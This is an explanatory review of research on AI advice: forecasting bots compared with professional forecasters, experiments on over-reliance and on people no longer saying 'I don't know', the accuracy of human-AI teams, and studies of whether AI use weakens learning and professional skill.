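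The forecasting site Metaculus runs a test that avoids some of these problems. Its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI bots during the same season. The professionals can discuss the questions with one another, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. To score a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

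Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the following averages for teams of leading bots:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Clear win for professionals? |
|---|---:|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

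The summer results, which Metaculus published on 1 December 2026, show almost no difference between the teams. If the professionals gave a 60% probability to what happened, the bots' summer score of −0.26 would mean that they gave it 59.8%, while a score of −20.03 would mean that they gave it about 49%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so these results apply to the best specialised systems and not to AI in general. In November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised ones.

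In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond matching people. In November 2026 it was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. AI may have less room to overtake people in forecasting, because even a perfect forecaster can only give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads.

Thoroughness seems to explain much of AI's success at forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) writes that AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, a bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with the company that made this bot, but a year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks hard-to-quantify judgement matters less than he had supposed, because people often fall back on it when a full analysis would take too long.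 If he is right, AI should also be useful on policy questions where the facts exist but nobody has had time to gather them.

### From forecasts to advice

A government choosing a policy needs forecasts of what will happen if it adopts the policy and what will happen if it doesn't. These conditional forecasts are harder to check because only one of the two futures occurs. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

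Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that crime will be higher next year if a city hires more police. This may be because cities hire police when crime is already rising, and the extra police could still reduce crime. The AI could try to separate cause from correlation by making forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but not for software. The institute's researchers are using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI can identify causes. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, though the game is much simpler than a real city.

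Forecasters also do badly on at least one subject that matters a great deal for strategy, AI itself. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These seven famous mathematics problems include the Riemann hypothesis. A single event given a 5% chance proves little, since such events should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A good record on elections and share prices may therefore be a poor guide to how well AI can advise governments about AI.

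Forecasts cannot settle questions of value either. Suppose a minister is considering a road that would save twelve lives a year but destroy an ancient wood. A good forecaster could tell her whether the estimate of twelve is right, which might resolve much of the disagreement. But no later event will show how many lives the wood is worth. An AI could still help by pointing out that she valued woods quite differently in an earlier decision, though she would have to decide which decision was wrong.

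Forecasting tournaments also supply the questions, while strategists and philosophers often have to work out what to ask. Dai says that if he had a strategically competent AI, he might first ask it what questions he should be asking. In philosophy, the right response may be to reject the question. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* gives the example of asking why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent, which he did not prove. The essay proposes having trained philosophers grade how a model reasons, including whether it identifies a false premise, weighs alternatives and keeps track of its uncertainty. The grades would give developers some feedback on a model's philosophical reasoning, but philosophers would often disagree about them.

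## How people judge while an AI adviser is at hand

Even reliable AI advice helps only if people use it well. They can err by following it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance).

The same person can both over-rely and under-rely on an AI. Suppose an accountant asks an AI 100 questions about tax law, and it answers 80 correctly. She follows 70 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so she under-relies on it ten times and over-relies on it fifteen times. Anyone who recorded only that she followed 85 of the 100 answers would think she trusted the AI about as much as she should, because 85 is close to the 80 it got right.

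Psychologists use three further terms for how people rely on machines. The oldest, automation bias, refers to particular errors that automated aids cause. A pilot may miss a fault because no warning light came on, or shut down a healthy engine because the display showed a fire. Cognitive offloading means handing a chosen task to a tool while keeping control of the result, as when the accountant uses a calculator to add up figures she has selected. Cognitive surrender means giving up that control and hardly checking the answer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students using AI for mathematics, argues that students still had to do the reasoning when they used calculators and search engines, whereas a chatbot can do it for them.

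Surrender isn't always a mistake, because someone who adopts every answer from a system that is nearly always right will usually be right. The term describes how a person came to accept advice, whether or not the advice was correct, whereas over-reliance means accepting advice that was wrong.

### When a chatbot is secretly wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested for cognitive surrender in three preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before they collected the data. The 1,372 participants gave 9,593 answers to questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

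Some participants could consult a chatbot as often as they liked during each puzzle, then enter whatever answer they chose. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The abstract of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* gives these changes as a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 15, but the loss is closer to 14.

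These averages include the puzzles on which people never opened the chat, which were almost half. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give anyway, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Some people who followed a wrong answer would have made the same error without the chatbot, so the drop in accuracy is a better measure of the damage.

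People with the chatbot also rated themselves more confident, at 77 out of 100 on average against 65 for those working alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than those who received fewer.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on puzzles without the chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. So hurried people with a correct chatbot did much better than unhurried people without one. This suggests that AI helps people who have to decide quickly if it is reliable, and harms them if it isn't.

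The third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% among people without rewards or feedback. Their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose from 30.7% to 45.5%, still far below the 64.2% they achieved on a puzzle without it.

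Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The distinction matters for questions whose answers take a long time to check, because a government can reward its analysts for accuracy but can't tell them immediately whether their advice on a trade war was right.

Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed hard thinking were less likely to. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching someone to enjoy thinking would protect them.

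### How accurate the adviser has to be

Whether the chatbot helps overall depends on how often it is right. If it is right with probability *p*, then on the headline figures from the first experiment:

average change in accuracy = 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) percentage points

This is zero when *p* is 0.375, so a chatbot that is right more than 37.5% of the time raises people's average accuracy, even though they follow most of its mistakes. If it is right 90% of the time, the gain is 22.5 − 1.5 = 21 points.

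On these puzzles, people do much better by surrendering to a good AI than by working alone. But a gain of 21 points takes them from about 46% to 67%, while the chatbot scores 90%. Much of the shortfall arises because people often didn't consult it. The experiment is famous for showing over-reliance, but if people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was 90% accurate, they would fail to use good advice far more often than they would accept bad advice.

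The break-even point also moves with the person's own ability. The table uses the exact accuracies rather than the rounded changes.

| Experiment | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

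Rewards and feedback made people better at solving the puzzles on their own, so they had less to gain from a correct chatbot and more to lose from a wrong one. In the second experiment, the break-even point was about 44% for people who used the chatbot at least twice and had no time limit, because they gained more when it was right and lost more when it was wrong.

One reason not to apply these numbers elsewhere is that the formula counts every error as equally bad. If a mistake caused by the AI did ten times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the break-even point would rise from 37.5% to about 86%. A doctor choosing a dose may well be in this position.

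The 25 and the 15 would probably also change with *p*. People who have used a chatbot for months and seen it get 95% of their questions right will probably check it less than people who started using one ten minutes ago, so each remaining error may do more damage. The errors in the experiment also fell at random, whereas a real AI tends to fail on particular kinds of question, possibly the ones where its user most needs help.

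Finally, a puzzle of this kind is easy to check if someone stops to do it. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20. A minister who receives a wrong analysis of another country's intentions cannot check it this way, and may accept it even after thinking hard.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people answered correctly, but a sensible person sometimes declines to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI affects that choice in five experiments with 3,132 people, who could leave any question blank or say they didn't know.

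The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the car a character drives in an Italian comedy. Few people write about such details, so a language model has little text to learn them from. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong. The researchers intended this, because if its advice had been reliable, it could have been sensible for people to stop answering "I don't know".

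The three most striking results come from different experiments and measure different things:

- In the second experiment, people without AI left 44% of the six questions unanswered. Among people who could ask the AI, this fell to 3%.
- In the last three experiments combined, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of all six questions correctly. With AI, they answered 9.2% correctly.
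- In the third experiment, again without money at stake, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100. This is a rating, not a percentage of people or answers.

Since accuracy fell, some people must have given up correct answers, or the chance of finding them, in favour of the AI's wrong ones. Accuracy was in both cases the share of all six questions answered correctly, so it could not have fallen just because people attempted questions they would otherwise have skipped.

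In every experiment but the first, people who received AI advice saw one of three recorded answers to each question. Under the paper's marking scheme, two of the eighteen recorded answers were roughly right. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored about 11%, close to what people with AI scored.

In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". This made them somewhat more careful. In the third experiment, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions rather than 5.4, and their accuracy with AI rose from 10% to 17%. But they still left only 2% of the questions unanswered. On these figures, people with AI lost about 38 cents each over the six questions and people without it lost about 7 cents, when they could have lost nothing by answering "I don't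 know" every time.

When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of the payments before every question, the share left unanswered rose from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it. They had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no sign of this. Money helped a little with or without AI, but far too little to undo the harm AI did.

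The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines increasingly do. When no money was at stake, the share of questions left unanswered fell from 35% to 1%, and accuracy fell from 27% to 7%. Participants had not chosen to consult the AI, so the effect does not depend on who already likes using chatbots.

This study agrees quite well with the finding that even a mediocre chatbot helps, though the two may seem to conflict. On the film questions, *p* was about 0.1, far below the break-even point, and the formula from the puzzle experiment predicts a fall of 11 points at that level. The actual fall was 18. People in the film experiments saw the AI's answer to at least nine in ten questions, compared with about half in the puzzle experiment. Adjusting for this raises the prediction to about 19. The questions were so different that a match this close is partly luck. But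 in both studies people's accuracy moved towards the AI's, and their confidence rose whether or not the AI's accuracy justified it.

The film study does not measure how often AI is wrong in ordinary use. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were often right, although all three failed the one about the car. Nobody yet knows whether people give up answering "I don't know" as completely when the AI is usually right. If they do, it will usually do them little harm, but they will have no warning when the harm is serious.

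### Why a person can make a good AI worse

In the puzzle experiment, people with a 90% accurate chatbot would have scored well below the chatbot itself. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern in the combined results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), where a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

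The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54.

In one of the experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI's 73% alone. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and the AI again scored 73%, but people with the AI's help did better than either, at 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

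Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, such as programs that sorted images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35.

The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI on its own. AI agents also did nearly all of the review, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two reviews with almost no studies in common reached the same conclusion, and the second covers much more capable AI.

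Simple arithmetic explains a good deal of this. Suppose an AI is right on 90 questions out of 100, and a person reviews every answer. If she wrongly changes one in ten of the right answers, she loses nine. There are only ten wrong answers for her to fix, so she has to fix nine of them just to break even. In general:

accuracy of the pair = *a* × *f* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Here *a* is how often the AI is right, *f* is how often the person follows it when it is right, and *r* is how often she finds the right answer when it is wrong. As *a* rises, she has more right answers to mistakenly reject and fewer wrong ones to correct. A person whose judgement hasn't changed can therefore go from improving on the AI's accuracy to reducing it, because the AI got better.

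This makes the common promise to keep a human in charge less reassuring as a guarantee of accuracy. There may be other good reasons for it, such as a law that requires a person to decide, or the risk that the AI pursues the wrong aims, which wouldn't show up in a test of accuracy. But if the only aim is accuracy and the AI is clearly better, the evidence favours letting it answer alone or changing how the person and the AI work together.

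### Forecasters and doctors

The evidence from forecasting is more encouraging. In a trial by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, some people made forecasts with an AI assistant built to advise like a superforecaster, others with one built to give noisy advice, and a comparison group with a less powerful model that offered no specific forecasting advice. Excluding one question with extreme results, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% relative to the comparison group, and the noisy one improved it by 29%.

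The noisy assistant helped a surprising amount, possibly because talking a question through with a capable model helps people even when its advice is unreliable, for example by bringing up facts they hadn't considered. The trial found no consistent evidence that AI mainly helped weaker forecasters, or that it made the average of everyone's forecasts less accurate by making them too alike. But the 41% and 29% figures come from an exploratory analysis, and a single question noticeably changed the results.

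The trial also compared people using a strong AI with people using a weaker one, rather than with the strong AI alone. The missing comparison matters more now that the best systems roughly match superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's test, because an ordinary forecaster who adjusts such a system's predictions may well make them worse.

Some people may still have something to add to an AI's advice. The title of *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) is also its conclusion. In the main study, 78 people worked in teams of three, some with a language model and some without. Among those with a model, some adopted its answer with little thought, some used it to check a guess they had already made, and some went back and forth with it. The study can't show that switching to going back and forth, or to any other style, would improve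 someone's forecasts, because people chose their own styles and those choices were associated with differences in skill.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found 274 randomised trials of computer advice, of which 149 were medical. Only 51 of the 274 dealt with the possibility that people change how they use advice as they get used to it.

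This is a serious gap because a doctor may use the same system thousands of times. She may start to accept its suggestions without checking them, get tired of its alerts and ignore them, or learn which suggestions deserve attention. Wang and Baiocchi therefore separate the immediate effect of first receiving advice from the habituation effect, the further change that comes with repeated use. The two add up to the full effect of giving someone the system.

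Suppose doctors diagnose 70 of every 100 patients correctly without AI, 80 when they first use it, and 76 after a year of using it. The immediate effect is +10, the habituation effect is −4 and the full effect is +6. A short trial would measure only the +10, so a hospital that bought the system because of that trial would gain less than it expected. A short trial could also underestimate the benefit, if doctors needed a year to learn when the system was wrong.

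*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) summarises research suggesting that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis, while novices are more easily misled by wrong advice. A hospital could therefore buy an excellent system and see no change in its diagnoses. In a separate study of three hospital departments, radiologists in two of them found it so tiring to reconcile the AI's findings with their own that they stopped using the AI's findings.

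### Designs that help people catch errors

An obvious remedy is to have the AI explain its answers, so that people can judge the reasoning. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* by giving 27 master's students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Each student first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change their answer again. The explanation was either a few lines of text or a coloured map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

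Students got 37.0% of the puzzles right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose significantly when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation didn't make them more accurate. The explanations also didn't help them catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, they got 33.7% of the puzzles right both before and after reading its explanation.

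When the AI disagreed with them, students who had been surer of their own answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, with switching falling from 82% at the lowest confidence to 36% at the highest. This would be useful if confident students were usually right, but it also makes it harder for the AI to correct mistakes that students are sure about.

Cohen and colleagues then compared several kinds of help on harder puzzles of the same type, with 100 students and an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. Students working alone scored 24.6%. With the AI's answer, they scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding an explanation, a coloured map or the probability that the AI gave to each option made no significant difference.

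Explanations worked much better on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. With 80 students and an AI that was again right 60% of the time, the results were:

| Help given | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
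| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who read the AI's own explanations did better than the AI. They followed more of its right answers and caught more of its wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. One likely reason is that the questions were written, so readers could check each step of an explanation against the text. With a visual pattern, they would have to turn the explanation back into a picture first.

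If these students had treated an AI that was right 90% of the time in exactly the same way, they would still have scored only about 85%, which is worse than the AI alone. On their figures, they would stop improving on the AI's accuracy once it reached about 81%. Each group had only 20 students, all with backgrounds in science or engineering, so the exact figures could easily be different elsewhere.

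The experiment may help explain why the two large reviews reached different conclusions about explanations from AI. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 review found that people gained more from AI when it explained itself. Generative AI can give explanations in ordinary language, and many of the newer tasks involve text. But the 2026 review compared different experiments, which also varied in many other ways.

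A more promising approach may be to divide the work so that the person doesn't review everything. Cohen and colleagues tested a rule for this on their visual puzzles. If the AI gave one option a much higher probability than any other, the rule accepted the AI's answer, and otherwise it kept the student's. This would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60% for the AI and 60.5% for the students who had seen the probabilities. The researchers calculated the rule's score afterwards from those students' existing answers, so it needs a fresh test. The rule also depends on the AI's probabilities being closer together when its answer is wrong. On the LSAT questions, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and the rule would have accepted many of them.

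Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. For example, someone writing a report on flood risk might have an AI gather the rainfall records while she interviews the engineers, instead of each drafting the whole report and her choosing between the drafts. The weaker partner then doesn't have to judge the stronger one's work, though someone still has to decide which of them is better at each part.

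An AI can also stay silent on some questions. Wolczynski and colleagues gave people personal finance decisions, with an AI that advised on either all or only some of them. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when it came less often, apparently because constantly weighing advice against their own view tired them. When the AI advised on every decision, they accepted less and less of its advice, even though all of it was sound. The other participants tended to accept less when the AI was sometimes silent. The AI chose at random when to stay silent, so one that held back only its doubtful answers might do more good.

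## What people can do once the AI is taken away

People who do well with an AI may do much worse without it. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a course at Brown University that officially banned AI. Students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm. The professor then held the final exam in person, under supervision, and the average fell to 49%.

The fall doesn't show that AI made anyone worse at the subject, because the final may have been harder and nobody knows how the same students would have done if they had never used AI. To measure AI's effect on unassisted ability, researchers have to randomly assign people to work with or without it, since those who choose to use it may already be weaker, busier or less interested. They then have to test everyone without AI, or they will mistake the AI's ability for the student's.

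Assisted performance can rise while unassisted ability falls, because the effort that produces good work is often also the practice that builds skill. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) presents an economic model of this in which a student working on an essay divides her effort between research and writing. Both add to her knowledge, which together with her writing determines the essay's quality.

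AI can change how much a student learns from writing an essay in two ways. As a tutor, it helps her learn more from each minute of research, which also gives her a reason to do more research. But if it writes the essay, her own effort no longer improves the result, so she makes less effort and learns less. She may hand in a better essay either way, but whether she knows more afterwards depends on whether she gains more from the tutoring than she loses by delegating.

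### Fractions, reading and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that used this design, with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people received twelve problems with fractions, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Just over half of them had a chatbot running on GPT-5 at the side of the screen. It already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues took skipping as a sign of giving up.

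The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. The table gives the results for the last three questions, when nobody could use AI.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, never had AI | Correct, had lost AI | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, had lost AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
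| Fractions | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is the most striking result but also the least trustworthy. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. People with the chatbot could solve enough problems by copying its answers, so the rule removed 26% of those without AI and only 3% of those with it. If everyone excluded would have scored zero on the last three problems, both groups would have scored about 55%.

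Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in the second experiment by giving everyone three easy problems without AI at the start. They then removed similar shares of both groups. The gap in accuracy shrank to 6 points (0.20 standard deviations), which is the better estimate for fractions. The difference in skipping was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Skipping questions seems to explain about half of the gap in the reading experiment, though the blogger Health Nerd (2026) argues in *Does Using AI For 10 Minutes Make You "Lazy And Dumb"?* that it explains nearly all of it. If we count only the questions people attempted, those who had lost the AI got roughly 83% right and the others 90%.

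Health Nerd also suggests that many people in the comparison group may have had ChatGPT open in another window, while those who had just lost their chatbot didn't bother to open one for the last three questions. This is possible, since participants earned about $3 each whatever they scored. Taking away someone's calculator halfway through a dull task might also make them try less hard without making them worse at arithmetic.

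The second experiment gives some evidence on which uses do less harm. Among people with the chatbot, the 61% who said they had used it mainly to get answers later got 65% of the problems right. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification got 76% right, about the same as people who never had AI. But the 12% who said they hadn't used the chatbot got 89% right, 12 points more than the people who never had AI. Leaving the chatbot unused can't have improved their skills, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined from the start, even though the easy opening problems showed no significant difference. The people who asked for answers may likewise have started out less able or less interested.

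These experiments took about fifteen minutes and tested people immediately, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next day. People don't forget how to subtract fractions in that time, so they probably just missed some practice and became less willing to try. That would matter a great deal if it built up over years of daily use, but very little if it wore off within hours.

### When AI teaches

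*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence because it reports a trial held in real lessons. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version of it, or only their books and notes. The tutoring version gave teacher-designed hints and avoided giving away answers.

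During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. The ordinary chatbot's users scored 17% lower than students who had practised with books, while the tutor's users did about as well as those students. So the tutor prevented the harm, but its advantage during practice did not clearly carry over to the exam.

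Other AI tutors have done better. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor carefully designed by the teaching staff. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and usually in less time, though students were tested straight after the lesson. Deming mentions a trial in Sierra Leone in which Gemini's Guided Learning tool produced very large gains in mathematics compared with ordinary teaching.

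However, students mostly use ordinary chatbots, and usually nobody controls how they use them. Contractor and Reyes studied this situation with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. Students in half of the computer rooms could use AI, and the rest could not. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and returned about a week later to take another test and write another essay, also without AI.

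On the immediate test, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead of the others, who averaged 50.0%. Graders also rated the AI group's second essays 0.24 standard deviations higher, but this difference could more easily be due to chance. Both groups had studied for the same length of time, but the students with AI had spent more of it reading and searching and less writing.

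Contractor and Reyes also read the chat logs to see how students had used AI. Those who asked it to explain things kept much of their advantage a week later. Those who had it do the work initially handed in much better essays than the comparison group, by 1.50 standard deviations, but wrote slightly worse ones when they had to work alone. This fits the model well, but only about seven students, 9% of AI users, were in the second group.

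The students overestimated how much AI helps. Those who weren't allowed to use it thought it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the real effect.

### What the reassuring reports tested

In autumn 2026 several reports suggested that fears about AI and critical thinking had gone too far. *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？* ("Will AI weaken students' critical thinking?"; Zhang, 2026), published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, summarised a *Nature* feature that found no settled answer, because studies disagreed and too few were rigorous and long-term. Critical thinking is also hard to measure because it depends on knowing the subject, so a historian who is good at judging old letters may be bad at judging a drug trial.

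Deming, an economist who had been pessimistic about AI in education, changed his mind after reading 75 studies, most of them randomised trials. He counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. To check whether researchers had been hiding bad results, he looked separately at the 14 studies he could confirm had published their plans in advance. Nine of those were positive, almost the same proportion as in the full set. He therefore found no sign of hidden results, though 14 studies are too few to rule them out.

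The 75 studies cover AI for learning, for feedback and for writing, so they don't all measure what students can do without AI. Contractor and Reyes collected 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, a respectable effect for an educational programme. But many of these experiments used specially designed tutors, so their results are weak evidence that ordinary chatbots are harmless.

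OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports an experiment that researchers at Bocconi University and OpenAI ran with more than 1,000 students. Access to ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning each improved students' work on a realistic assignment, in different ways. The result is encouraging for work done with AI, but it doesn't show whether students who had used ChatGPT would reason better on the next assignment without it.

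None of these results shows that AI leaves critical thinking unharmed in general. The trial at Middlebury comes closest, because students had to write a second essay a week after using AI, analysing a subject and supporting their view with evidence. But they had used AI in the experiment for 35 minutes at most. As Illingworth and Austin (2026) write in *AI Changes the Learner. But Do We Know How?*, no study has yet shown that AI durably changes a learner's judgement, for better or worse.

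### Doctors, programmers and lawyers

The best-known evidence of harm to professionals comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations that the doctors did without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

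We would expect this drop if the doctors had grown used to the AI pointing things out, but the study didn't randomly assign them to use AI. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, with and without AI, against 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before it arrived. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems help, so this lower rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions had also changed. The study justifies a randomised trial of deskilling, but we can't use it to work out how much of the six-point fall was due to AI.

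Contractor and Reyes summarise several experiments on other kinds of work, with mixed results. Programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar software library did substantially worse on a later test without it. A drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. One possible reason is that the juniors could see that the assistant's draft differed from theirs but, unlike the senior lawyers, couldn't see why it was better. If this is common, AI may improve the skills of people who are already highly skilled but do little for those who are supposed to replace them.

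### Weaker evidence: surveys and brain recordings

Much of what people have heard about AI damaging the mind comes from studies that cannot show that it does. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help. Those using ChatGPT had the weakest connections between brain regions. Only 18 people returned for the last session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written without help used it.

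Someone who lets ChatGPT write an essay is doing less work, so we would expect less brain activity during the task. That isn't evidence that their brain has become less capable. The researcher Sam Gilbert told Nautilus that such recordings show how people approach one particular task, and that he knew of no neural evidence that technology is harming overall cognitive skills. But few people have looked for such evidence, so its absence isn't very reassuring. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* points out that brain studies often take three years or more to reach publication, which was longer than chatbots had existed at the time.

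Surveys cover people's ordinary lives, but they can't separate cause from effect. For *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI and used it routinely said they reflected less, thought less critically and felt less need to understand their coursework. AI may have caused this, but students who never much wanted to understand their coursework also have the most reason to hand it to AI.

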